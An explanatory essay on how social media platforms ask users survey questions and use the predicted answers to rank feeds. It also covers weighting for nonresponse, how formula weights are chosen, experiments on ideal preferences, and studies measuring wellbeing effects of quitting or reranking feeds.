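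TikTok refines the method by predicting how likely each user is to answer a given survey. One of the best predictors is how many surveys the person has already completed. Yu and colleagues then weight each answer by one divided by the predicted chance, so an answer from someone with a 10 per cent chance counts ten times. The weighting becomes unstable when the chances are very small, since one answer from someone with a 0.1 per cent chance would count a thousand times.

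Bakhshi and colleagues dealt with this by trimming the extremes. They chose weights that made respondents resemble the intended population in age, region, time on the platform and level of activity, with every difference below a tenth of a standard deviation. But that shows balance only in the characteristics they measured. People who are fed up with the platform may ignore its surveys for that reason, even if they match respondents in age and activity.

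In the worked example, suppose only 30 per cent of the light users who stayed silent would have approved. Since almost nobody answers, the true rate would be close to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent, but the weighted rate would still be 48. Duan and colleagues admit that they cannot tell how much bias remains in their own figures without finding another way to reach the people who did not respond. A platform could pay a small random sample of these non-respondents to answer by email or telephone, and compare their replies with the weighted estimate.

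### Letting return visits choose the question

Bakhshi and colleagues compared their three questions by how well the answers predicted whether a user would come back the next day. Their baseline model used each user's activity that day and over the past 28 days, along with their reaction to the video, and was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer to the return question raised this to 83 per cent. Accuracy was 78.0 per cent with the worth question and 78.2 per cent with the interest question, neither a significant improvement.

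The return question also improved predictions for people with little history on the platform. Accuracy rose from 73 to 76 per cent, and the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen returner above a randomly chosen non-returner rose from 0.63 to 0.70.

Unsurprisingly, people who say they will come back are more likely to do so. Someone with a long train journey tomorrow can expect to open the app whatever they thought of the video, and the model has data on their past habits but not their plans. The result therefore shows that users can forecast their own behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular video brought them back.

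An experiment comes closer to testing that. Meta trained a model to predict answers to the return question, used the predictions to adjust the ranking for some users, and compared them with other users for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, or three in every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 per cent. (The paper gives all of these as percentage points, which makes no sense for a count of sessions, so they are presumably relative changes.)

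The fall in complaints suggests that the new ranking removed some posts that users did not want. But no group had a feed ranked by the worth or interest question, so the experiment cannot show that the return question makes the best feed. The outcomes were all behaviour or automatic ratings of content, and did not include users' answers about which feed they preferred.

The larger problem is how Meta picked the return question. Choosing whichever question best predicts return visits still selects for engagement, though indirectly. A video that persuades someone to go to bed early may be completely worth their time and make them less likely to be back at midnight. The first part of a six-part cliffhanger could bring them back without being worth their time. A question that detected this difference would look useless on Meta's test, because its answers would measure something other than whether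 people return.

In a preprint of October 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the return question as a way to capture long-term satisfaction. In the published version, they limit the claim to return over a short period and acknowledge that the results do not establish longer-run value to users, although the subtitle still includes "long-term user value". Other platforms use similar tests. For example, Yu and colleagues support TikTok's satisfaction survey by citing its strong correlation with the number of daily users.

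To learn which question best reflects its users' considered wishes, a platform would need a standard other than the number of visits. It could put each of the three questions to a different group of users in the feed, then show them the same videos a few days later, away from the feed, and ask whether they were glad to have seen them. The best in-feed question would be the one whose answers most closely matched these later judgements, though the later judgements could also be wrong.

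### Prompts to reflect while scrolling

Users could also say what they want by changing their settings. Where people use them, controls are the most robust evidence of long-term value to the user, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025). But few people use them, and the default strongly influences the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on hiding the number of likes. When users had to turn this setting on, 0.72 per cent did, and when it was on from the start, 35 per cent left it on, so neither figure can be read as the share of people who want likes hidden.

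Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts by Barua and colleagues, is designed to bring such choices into the feed. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass suggests adding video games to their avoid list. It prompts the user when it is unclear whether a clip fits one of their wishes, and it periodically shows a summary of what they have been watching. To change the feed, it plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab, inserts some directly and hides unwanted ones.

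Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight people used the full version. The other seven used a version without the prompts, so they had to remember to update their wishes and request changes to the feed themselves. People with the full version revised their wishes 92 times in total. The comparison group did so once, and one person in that group forgot that the tool existed.

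On average, 49.3 per cent of the videos shown to Compass users matched something they had asked to see more of, against 20.3 per cent in the comparison group. This difference does not isolate the effect of reflection, because Compass also adjusted the feed automatically far more often, and revising a wish can broaden it, so that more videos count as matches. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they avoided unwanted content. The study had few participants, who were recruited through personal contacts and used desktop computers.

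Users mostly asked for subjects, such as the history of the Beatles or restaurants in New York, and seldom mentioned the pace of the feed or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues think that prompts in the feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. Such prompts seem suited to learning which videos people want, but a question asked later, outside the feed, is better for learning whether they want to be scrolling at all.

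Group deliberation takes longer still. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. A deliberative poll about a feed would let users hear about side effects they had never considered and arguments they disliked. It could help with questions about shared rules, such as whether autoplay should be on by default. A platform cannot use it to learn whether one particular user wants more cooking videos, and a confident speaker may sway a group without giving it better reasons. If several groups discussed the same question separately, the platform could see how much the conclusion depends on who took part.

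### Testing the answers

People may give the answer that makes them look good. Several of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted have seen large differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Survey researchers use indirect questions like the second to spare people embarrassment, but users may answer with their honest opinion of how others would react.

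A list experiment avoids this problem. A random half of users see three harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same three plus "I enjoy watching strangers argue". If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, about 50 per cent of users enjoy the arguments. If only 30 per cent admit it when asked directly, another 20 per cent enjoy them but are too embarrassed to say so.

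Other answers are sincere but idle. A user may ask for documentaries and then skip every one. Compass provides some evidence that most requests are not like this. Its users spent 58.7 per cent of their watch time on videos they had asked for, a larger share than those videos took up in the feed, though they knew that researchers were studying them. To find out which requests are idle, a platform could grant a request to a random half of the users who make it, then ask all of them a month later whether they still want it. If users who got documentaries skip them and withdraw the request, it was idle. If they skip them but still want them, their impulses really do conflict with their judgement, and deleting the request would be a mistake.

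The design of a survey may also influence people's answers. *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction* (2021), a study of search results, acknowledges that an early question asking people to reflect may have hinted at what was coming and influenced their later choices. Its response options always appeared in the same order, which can favour some over others. Bakhshi and colleagues randomised the order in their study for this reason.

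Randomising does not help if people had no opinion until someone asked. That is not always a problem, since reflection often means forming a view, but people may accept any view they are offered. Compass could test for this by occasionally suggesting a topic unrelated to anything the person has watched or said. If users accept these suggestions nearly as often as the real ones, and drop them as quickly, the prompts are creating the preferences they are meant to uncover.

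Finally, people get tired of surveys. Guo and colleagues used one question about regret instead of an established five-question scale because participants had to rate every session. Duan and colleagues found that surveys in the LinkedIn app reduced activity, but that the effect soon disappeared if the company left enough time between surveys. But the quality of answers can decline before people stop responding. To check for this, a platform can randomly vary how many surveys people receive and occasionally repeat a question about the same video. If those who receive the most surveys contradict themselves more often, or choose the same option whatever the video, the platform is surveying them too often.

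## Ranking on users' answers

Even a platform that asks good questions gets far too few answers to rank with them directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video feed at the Chinese company Kuaishou. A survey appears on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2 per cent of the surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The feed has to score every candidate video for every user, including videos that nobody has rated and users who never respond.

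### Predicting the answer

Platforms fill the gap with a model that predicts what each user would say:

1. Ask a random sample of users about videos in their feeds, and weight the answers to correct for who responds.
2. Attach to each answer what the platform knew beforehand, such as the video's topic and language, the user's history, and the predicted chance that this user would like or finish the video.
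3. Train a model to predict the answer from this information.
4. Run the model on every candidate and add the predicted answer to the value formula.

A few thousand answers a day can influence the ranking of billions of posts, because the model applies patterns from those answers to other posts and users. If people who follow cooking accounts tend to call long lessons worth their time, the model can predict that another follower, who has never seen a survey, would say the same of a lesson uploaded a minute ago.

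TikTok's formula has a separate term for each possible answer. Yu and colleagues write it as:

final score = w₁ × P(answer 1) + w₂ × P(answer 2) + … + other scores

The other scores include predicted likes and follows. A negative weight on "I don't like it" lowers a video's rank if the user would probably give that answer. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent.

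One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the answers themselves. Such a model can improve a feed on average over millions of choices, but it poorly predicts what one person will think of one video.

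Kuaishou's method uses survey answers to train its ranking model but has no survey term in the final score, so an auditor would not find a survey weight in the value formula. Li and colleagues found that behavioural records heavily outweigh the answers when one model learns from both, so they built a separate part of the network that learns only from surveys. During training, this part pulls the main ranking model towards videos that users said they were satisfied with. Two numbers in the training objective set how strongly the surveys influence the main model, and only that model's score orders the feed.

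### What the weight does

Take the argument (A), the cooking lesson (B) and the friend's news (C) again, and let the platform rank them by:

score = P(finish) + w × P(worth the time)

| w | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.90 | B, C, A |

The lesson ranks above the argument when 0.4 + 0.7w is greater than 0.6 + 0.2w, which happens when w is above 0.4. The friend's news ranks above the argument when w is above 0.75. At a weight of 0.4, a 10-point rise in the chance that the user calls a video worth their time offsets a 4-point drop in the chance that they finish it.

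The effect of a weight, however, depends on the spread of the predictions it multiplies. A model's uncertain predictions will stay close to the average. Suppose the model puts the three videos in the right order but gives them chances of 0.44, 0.54 and 0.52 instead of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. The lesson now overtakes the argument only when w passes 2, and the friend's news does so only when w passes 3.75. A platform could truthfully say that it gives survey answers the same weight as finished videos (w = 1) and still show the videos in the order that finishing alone would produce. An auditor would learn more from how often the survey term changes which posts reach the top of the feed than from the weight alone.

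If the platform cared only about users' answers, it would rank by the predicted answer alone. The survey model already uses behaviour as evidence of what people would say, so adding a separate term for finishing makes behaviour a goal in itself. The platform may have good reasons to do this, such as distrust of the question or of a model trained on little data. But whoever sets w is choosing how much weight to give revealed preferences relative to stated ones.

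### Who sets the weight

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out the best weights for showing people what they would value on reflection. In the paper's model, the best weight on a signal is proportional to its *value-faithfulness* divided by the variance of its predictions. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the signal is for a better item than for a worse one.

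Suppose users are 10 points more likely to finish the better of two videos and 40 points more likely to call it worth their time. Finishing is easy to predict, with a variance of 0.01, while the survey prediction is based on few answers and has a variance of 0.08. The weights should then be in the ratio 0.1/0.01 to 0.4/0.08, or 10 to 5, so the survey gets half the weight of finishing even though it is four times as informative. If four times as many answers cut its variance to 0.02, it should get twice the weight of finishing. This applies to predictions that are right on average but noisy. If the model already keeps uncertain predictions close to the average, it has made part of this correction, and giving the survey a low weight as well would discount it twice.

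Milli and colleagues tried the formula on data about some 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They compared its weights with those Facebook reportedly used in 2017, when a "love", "angry" or other emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like. The formula's weights put more valuable links at the top, with less misinformation and better-quality sources. But the formula can find the best weights only after someone chooses a target, and Milli and colleagues used the "love" reaction as their standard for "valuable", which is itself a form of engagement.

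Employees choose the weights using experiments, surveys and their own judgement. The full formula often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would maximise retention. Experiments need so many users and so much time that a platform can try only a few combinations. Platforms have plenty of records of past behaviour, but people who see or do different things also differ in ways the records don't capture.

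Staff incentives limit the choice further. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, companies often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement, and most do not keep a comparison group for longer than three months. A rule against launching anything that reduces engagement in a two-week test limits how high w can be set. With the three videos, banning any fall in the chance that users finish the top video would keep w below 0.4, even if the company said it valued users' time, so whoever wrote the launch rule would have chosen the target, perhaps without knowing it.

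A company that instead sets w to maximise retention is still targeting behaviour.

Users could also make the choice themselves. In an experiment by Schleef (2026), people chose options with higher expected value when they used an algorithm that served only their interests than when they used a biased one. But the amount they would pay for the better recommendations varied widely, so a platform that charged for them would leave some users with the biased version.

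### The Facebook Reels survey model

Meta's January 2026 report on Reels is the most detailed recent account of a survey model in use. Each day, Facebook randomly selects viewing sessions and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale of 1 to 5. It collects thousands of responses a day, corrects for who was asked and who answered, and converts each response to a yes or a no. A small model then learns to predict that answer, mainly from the large ranking model's existing predictions about the same user and video.

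The value formula uses the result to give likely matches a modest boost and demote unlikely ones. The platform also uses the result to revise its profile of each user's interests, which helps select the candidate videos. This earlier step matters because the formula can't promote a video that was never a candidate.

Meta compared the model with its previous rules of thumb for detecting interest.

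| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of users' matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, the figures in each column imply that about 39 per cent of the rated videos were matches. Predicting "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model improves on the old rules, but they were a weak baseline, and more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches are not matches.

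In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

Ratings and engagement both rose, so Meta did not have to choose between them. This is good for users whose feeds were full of generic popular videos, and it suggests that some of the apparent conflict between the two targets came from poor prediction. It is weaker evidence about people who watch videos they wish they didn't, because the interest question does not identify those videos. For someone trying to give up celebrity gossip, the model would find more of it.

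### What platforms know and what they have published

At a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms reported that they had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. Published figures also show lower use with chronological feeds. Time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram in three-month experiments in 2020, and Twitter users on a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

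These figures measure time and views, though, and the evidence on return visits comes mostly from what companies said at the workshop. The comparison was also with each platform's full ranking, which includes much besides predicted engagement, so it can't show that engagement terms alone keep people coming back.

Quality signals seem to help with retention as well. A quality signal is a score for a post that doesn't depend on who sees it, such as the chance that the post is clickbait. Facebook removed many of these signals from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but overtook the comparison group's within three months. A two-week test would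 probably have been misleading in both cases. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta and co-wrote the workshop paper, says in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a gain in two years.

Ranking on predicted survey answers can also improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether users would say a post was worth their time to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. But Cunningham writes that companies have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about nudity, bad language and partisan posts, so a regulator who wants people to see less of this material can't count on survey-based ranking to reduce it.

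Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that such predictions improve it. Companies have since published some evidence, including the tiny rise in sessions that Bakhshi and colleagues measured at Meta. Li and colleagues tested Kuaishou's method for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93 per cent in one and 0.53 per cent in the other, watch time by about half a per cent, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.04 per cent. The researchers describe this as sustained value to users, but a week is too short to establish that.

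Two other claims had little public evidence to support them. One is that platforms can use surveys about people's overall experience to steer a feed towards long-term outcomes such as wellbeing or less polarisation. The other is that explaining recommendations to users makes them more likely to return.

It is also unclear how widely platforms use surveys to rank feeds. Most platforms at the workshop said they did, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the practice "far from pervasive" and says that companies often use surveys only to gauge general sentiment. The workshop probably attracted companies already interested in ranking on surveys.

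### Recommending what people ideally want

None of these company tests compared a feed built on users' behaviour with one built on what they want on reflection. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues came closer in a study of news articles (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 articles, and trained separate models to predict the two ratings.

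In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The software then recommended one of ten other articles to each person. Depending on the person's group, it chose the article that the "actual" model predicted they would actually want most, the one that the "ideal" model predicted they would ideally want most, or one at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models picked different articles.

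| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked on the ideal recommendations less and enjoyed them less, but had a higher opinion of them and of the company. The ideal recommendations tended to be articles such as personal finance tips, while the actual recommendations tended to be articles such as one about a paternity scandal.

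The trade looks favourable in the ratings from the first study. Among people whose two recommendations would have differed, switching from the actual article to the ideal one lowered their actual-preference rating by 4.4 points out of 100 and raised their ideal-preference rating by 14.8. A value formula that adds w times the ideal-preference rating to the actual-preference rating would therefore score the ideal article higher, on average, at any w above about 0.3.

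The gains are less certain on a real feed, where people can scroll past recommended articles. Participants were told that if they declined the recommendation, they would get a random article from the ten instead, and 60 per cent of the ideal group declined. Everyone then read the recommended article anyway. This let Khambatta and colleagues compare the two groups fairly, but it also meant that people read ideal articles they would otherwise have skipped.

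By a rough calculation, the ideal recommendations lose almost all their advantage because fewer people accept them. If each point above 1 on the "better off" scale counts as a unit of benefit, and people who decline an article get nothing from it, the actual recommendations yield 0.52 × 2.20 ≈ 1.14 units per person and the ideal ones yield 0.40 × 2.91 ≈ 1.16. The scale was not designed for such arithmetic, and people who decline an article may do something better with the time. Still, a platform that ranks by ideals has to find articles that people will open as well as approve of.

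The benefits were also what people reported immediately after reading one article. Someone may feel better off after reading finance tips but never act on them, or may claim to feel better off because that is the respectable answer. An "ideal" preference that a person states in a few seconds, with no new information, still falls short of a reflective one.

### Engagement by another route

A survey model that learns from engagement predictions can end up reproducing them. Suppose the model uses only two inputs and finds that:

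predicted answer = 0.1 + 0.5 × P(finish) + 0.3 × P(like)

Suppose a platform predicts users' survey answers as 0.1 + 0.5 × P(finish) + 0.3 × P(like). If it adds this prediction to a ranking formula that was P(finish) + P(like), the new score is 0.1 + 1.5 × P(finish) + 1.3 × P(like). The survey has only changed the weights on behaviour. That may be worth doing, especially if some behaviour deserves a negative weight. But two videos with the same engagement predictions will always get the same predicted answer, even if users are glad to have watched one and regret the other.

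Meta's model also uses information about the content and the user, so it can in principle tell such videos apart. An engineer can test whether a model does this by grouping videos by predicted engagement and checking whether predicted survey answers still match real ones within each group. If they don't, the platform has built a second engagement model. The engineer could also send extra surveys where predicted engagement and predicted answers disagree most, since those responses are the most informative.

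Choosing which video views to survey can introduce the same problem. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so its model gets no answers about videos that people skipped immediately. Li and colleagues also check their survey by showing that satisfied users engage more than usual with a video and dissatisfied users less. This is evidence that people do not answer at random, although there would be no reason to collect answers if they always agreed with behaviour.

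### Creators and rare tastes

Creators adapt to whatever a feed rewards. According to leaked Facebook documents quoted by Milli and colleagues, European political parties felt that a ranking change had forced them to be more negative. Although creators cannot see survey answers, they can adapt to them by watching which of their videos spread. If a moving last line makes people say a video was worth their time, more videos will end with one, whether or not the rest of the video has improved.

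In the model by Milli and colleagues, two creators put equal effort into manipulating the score, so their efforts cancel out and only the creators are worse off. This depends on manipulation being equally burdensome for both. A creator with fewer scruples could gain an advantage over the other, and users would then see worse videos. But surveys are harder for an organised group to flood than likes and reports, because the platform decides whom to ask.

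If predicted answers keep rising while real answers from a new sample do not, that is a sign of manipulation. If creators have learned to influence the real answers too, the platform will need to ask a different question, or ask the same one a day later, to detect it. An improvement that appears only in answers to the original question is suspect. Judging a model by the survey it was trained on, as Meta seems to have done with its ratings for Reels, would not reveal this kind of manipulation.

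Ranking on survey answers can also fail people with unusual tastes. Suppose that 2 per cent of users love videos of church bell-ringing and have a 90 per cent chance of calling one worth their time, while everyone else has a 10 per cent chance. If the model cannot identify the enthusiasts, it predicts about 12 per cent for everybody, and the videos disappear from the feeds of the people who would value them most. With so few answers, the survey may not have reached a single enthusiast. Clicks are plentiful enough for the model to identify them, which is a good reason to keep behaviour among its inputs.

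Meta reports the opposite result for Reels, which showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Its survey question probably helps, because it asks about the user's own interests rather than quality in general. Meta still lists users with little history among those it needs to serve better. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same survey model can perform differently on content about cats and content about politics, so a good average may hide large errors on some topics.

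Rankings based on ideals may be especially likely to show everyone the same things. In the first study by Khambatta and colleagues, giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating scored 65.1 out of 100, and personalising the choice raised this only to 68.3. For actual preferences, personalising raised the score from 52.5 to 59.1. People's ideals may be more alike than their tastes, or the model may have been worse at detecting differences in ideals. A platform could distinguish these explanations by collecting many more answers from a small group of users and training on those. If personalising then helps much more, the model was the cause.

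## Measuring whether a feed improves wellbeing

A user can rate every video as worth the time and still feel no better a month later, so an experiment on wellbeing has to include questions about users' wellbeing as well as the videos. The choice of questions matters because the common measures capture different things and change at different speeds.

### What the scales capture

| Measure | What people report | Period covered |
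|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Whether reading the platform makes them angry, sad or disgusted | Today |
| Experiences on the platform | Whether they learned something useful there, or saw something that affected them badly | Two weeks |
| General wellbeing | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | Two weeks |
| Anxiety and depression | How much of the time they felt anxious or depressed | Four weeks |
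| Life satisfaction | How satisfied they are with their life as a whole | No fixed period |

Mood can change within seconds, so researchers can trace it to a single post, as Milli and colleagues did when they asked Twitter users how each post made them feel. But moods pass quickly, and a bad mood isn't always a bad outcome. Someone whose parents live near a flood will want to hear about it, however upsetting the news. Life satisfaction, by contrast, is too broad a measure, because people who rate their whole lives are thinking about health, work and family, and the order of posts on Instagram is a tiny part of that.

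The general wellbeing questions in the table are the WHO-5, a five-item index from the World Health Organization. One item measures how often people woke up feeling rested. A feed that keeps them scrolling past midnight would lower that score, but reordering the posts might not change it if they still went to bed at the same time. Questions about anxiety and depression come closest to what a doctor would call harm, though a self-report of often feeling depressed is not a diagnosis.

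Questions about experiences name the platform, which makes the answers easier to connect to its ranking. These answers also tend to change more readily with the ranking than answers to broad questions about attitudes do, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the largest public experiment of this kind.

The broader scales can't identify a cause on their own, because someone who has felt low for two weeks may not know whether the feed or the winter is responsible. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't solve this, since unhappy people may scroll more. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tried the standard non-experimental methods on their own data in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* and found that the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.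 A platform therefore needs to assign people to feeds at random.

### Paying people to quit

The best-known experiments of this type remove the platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomised 2,897 people and had some deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm election. Those who deactivated it spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose and their political views became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and valued it less.

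Academics and Meta then ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with the academics having the final say over the analysis. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks, and the others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Both groups therefore experienced quitting, and the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

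The results are in standard deviations (SD) of people's answers.

| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happier | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Less depressed | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Less anxious | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| All three combined | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Time on the deactivated app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No clear change |

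These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions. The Instagram result is also less certain. It would be statistically significant on its own, but it does not meet the threshold the researchers set in advance once they adjust for the 61 outcomes in the wider study.

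Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who did were willing to give up the platform for $25 a week. People who can't imagine leaving would have refused, and they might have benefited from leaving more or less than the participants did. Participants also knew that they had quit and may have expected to feel better, although the control group also quit for a week, which reduces this problem.

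The timing of the final survey may have made the effects look smaller than they were. Participants regained access to their accounts on 4 November but could answer until 18 November, and the questions covered the previous four weeks. Someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks without the app and two weeks with it.

### Why quitting is a poor guide to ranking

Someone who quits a platform gives up the arguments, the friends' news, the notifications and the late nights all at once, so the effect of quitting can differ from the effect of changing the ranking. Suppose that over five weeks the arguments in a feed lower a user's wellbeing by 0.16 SD and the friends' news raises it by 0.10 SD. Quitting would improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD, but a ranking that removed the arguments and kept the friends' news would improve it by 0.16 SD. Suppose instead that the posts have no effect,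 and the feed lowers wellbeing by 0.06 SD only because the user stays up late to read it. Quitting would again improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD, but reordering the posts would help only if it also led the user to go to bed earlier.

An experiment on quitting produces the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether the ranking is the problem. The benefit of quitting also isn't an upper limit on the benefit a better ranking could bring, since in the first case users are better off with the better ranking than they are leaving.

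The effect of quitting also depends on what people do instead. In the 2020 experiment, people who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who quit Instagram spent all of it on other apps. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the effects come mostly from differences between these platforms and the apps that replaced them. Some of those apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, also have ranked feeds, so the Instagram experiment partly compares one ranked feed with several others. Each participant also quit while their friends stayed, and the collective trap around TikTok suggests that this differs from everyone quitting together.

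### How many people a test needs

An experiment on ranking avoids these problems, because both groups keep the platform and only the order or choice of posts differs. But the effects are likely to be small, and small effects require very large groups. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that the test will detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five, and will raise a false alarm one time in 20 if there is no effect. For two equal groups and an effect of *d* standard deviations:

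people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. This number counts only people who answer the final survey. At the 0.6 per cent response rate that LinkedIn had in its apps, getting 17,400 answers per group would take 2.9 million invitations per group.

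Asking people the same questions before the experiment helps, because the analysis can then remove much of the difference between cheerful and gloomy people. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the number of participants needed falls by about half, to roughly 8,900 per group for an effect of 0.03 SD. Very few academic studies could recruit that many. A large platform could, but not for each of the many small ranking changes it tests in a year.

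### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows that researchers outside a platform can test changes to its feed. Stray and colleagues chose three new ranking methods through a competition, added two of their own and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened one of the sites, the extension sent the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order, so that everyone had the same delay.

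Two of the methods reordered posts with software that detects qualities such as compassion, curiosity and insult. The other three inserted new posts. One added news from a varied list of sources, another added political posts that a language model predicted would interest both parties, and the third added posts that break political stereotypes. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with a star for those significant at the 5 per cent level.

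| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experiences | Wellbeing (WHO-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Posts that break stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Political posts for both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

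Polarization here is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one, so a negative number is an improvement. The overall change was about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. For experiences, a negative number means people reported worse ones.

The estimated effect on wellbeing is −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019 and a 95 per cent range from −0.040 to 0.034. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain or loss of 0.03 SD. It had only about one chance in three of detecting an effect of that size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detection, the effect would have had to be about 0.053 SD, nearly as large as the effect of quitting Facebook.

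There was also little reason to expect an effect that large. The extension could not change what people saw on their phones, and browser use averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit across all participants and days, although just over half of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Leaving Facebook removed 37 minutes a day and improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD, so rearranging about 10 minutes was unlikely to do as much. The five methods also had goals other than wellbeing. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to increase knowledge of the news but failed to do so.

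The fall in reported experiences (p ≈ 0.002) is better supported than the fall in polarization (p ≈ 0.02). With ten main outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which only the first of these results meets.

The fall is harder to interpret. The index combines four questions about each platform: whether people had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, saw something that affected them badly, or saw something bad for the world. It could fall because good experiences became rarer or because bad ones became more common. Someone who sees more accurate news about a war may well report seeing more content that is bad for the world, even if the feed has not become worse.

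Stray and colleagues do not know why the added news and the stereotype-breaking posts did worst. They suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that posts from strangers may have displaced posts that users valued. One result counts against the last explanation, since the ranking that inserted political posts for both parties also brought in strangers' posts but barely changed the index.

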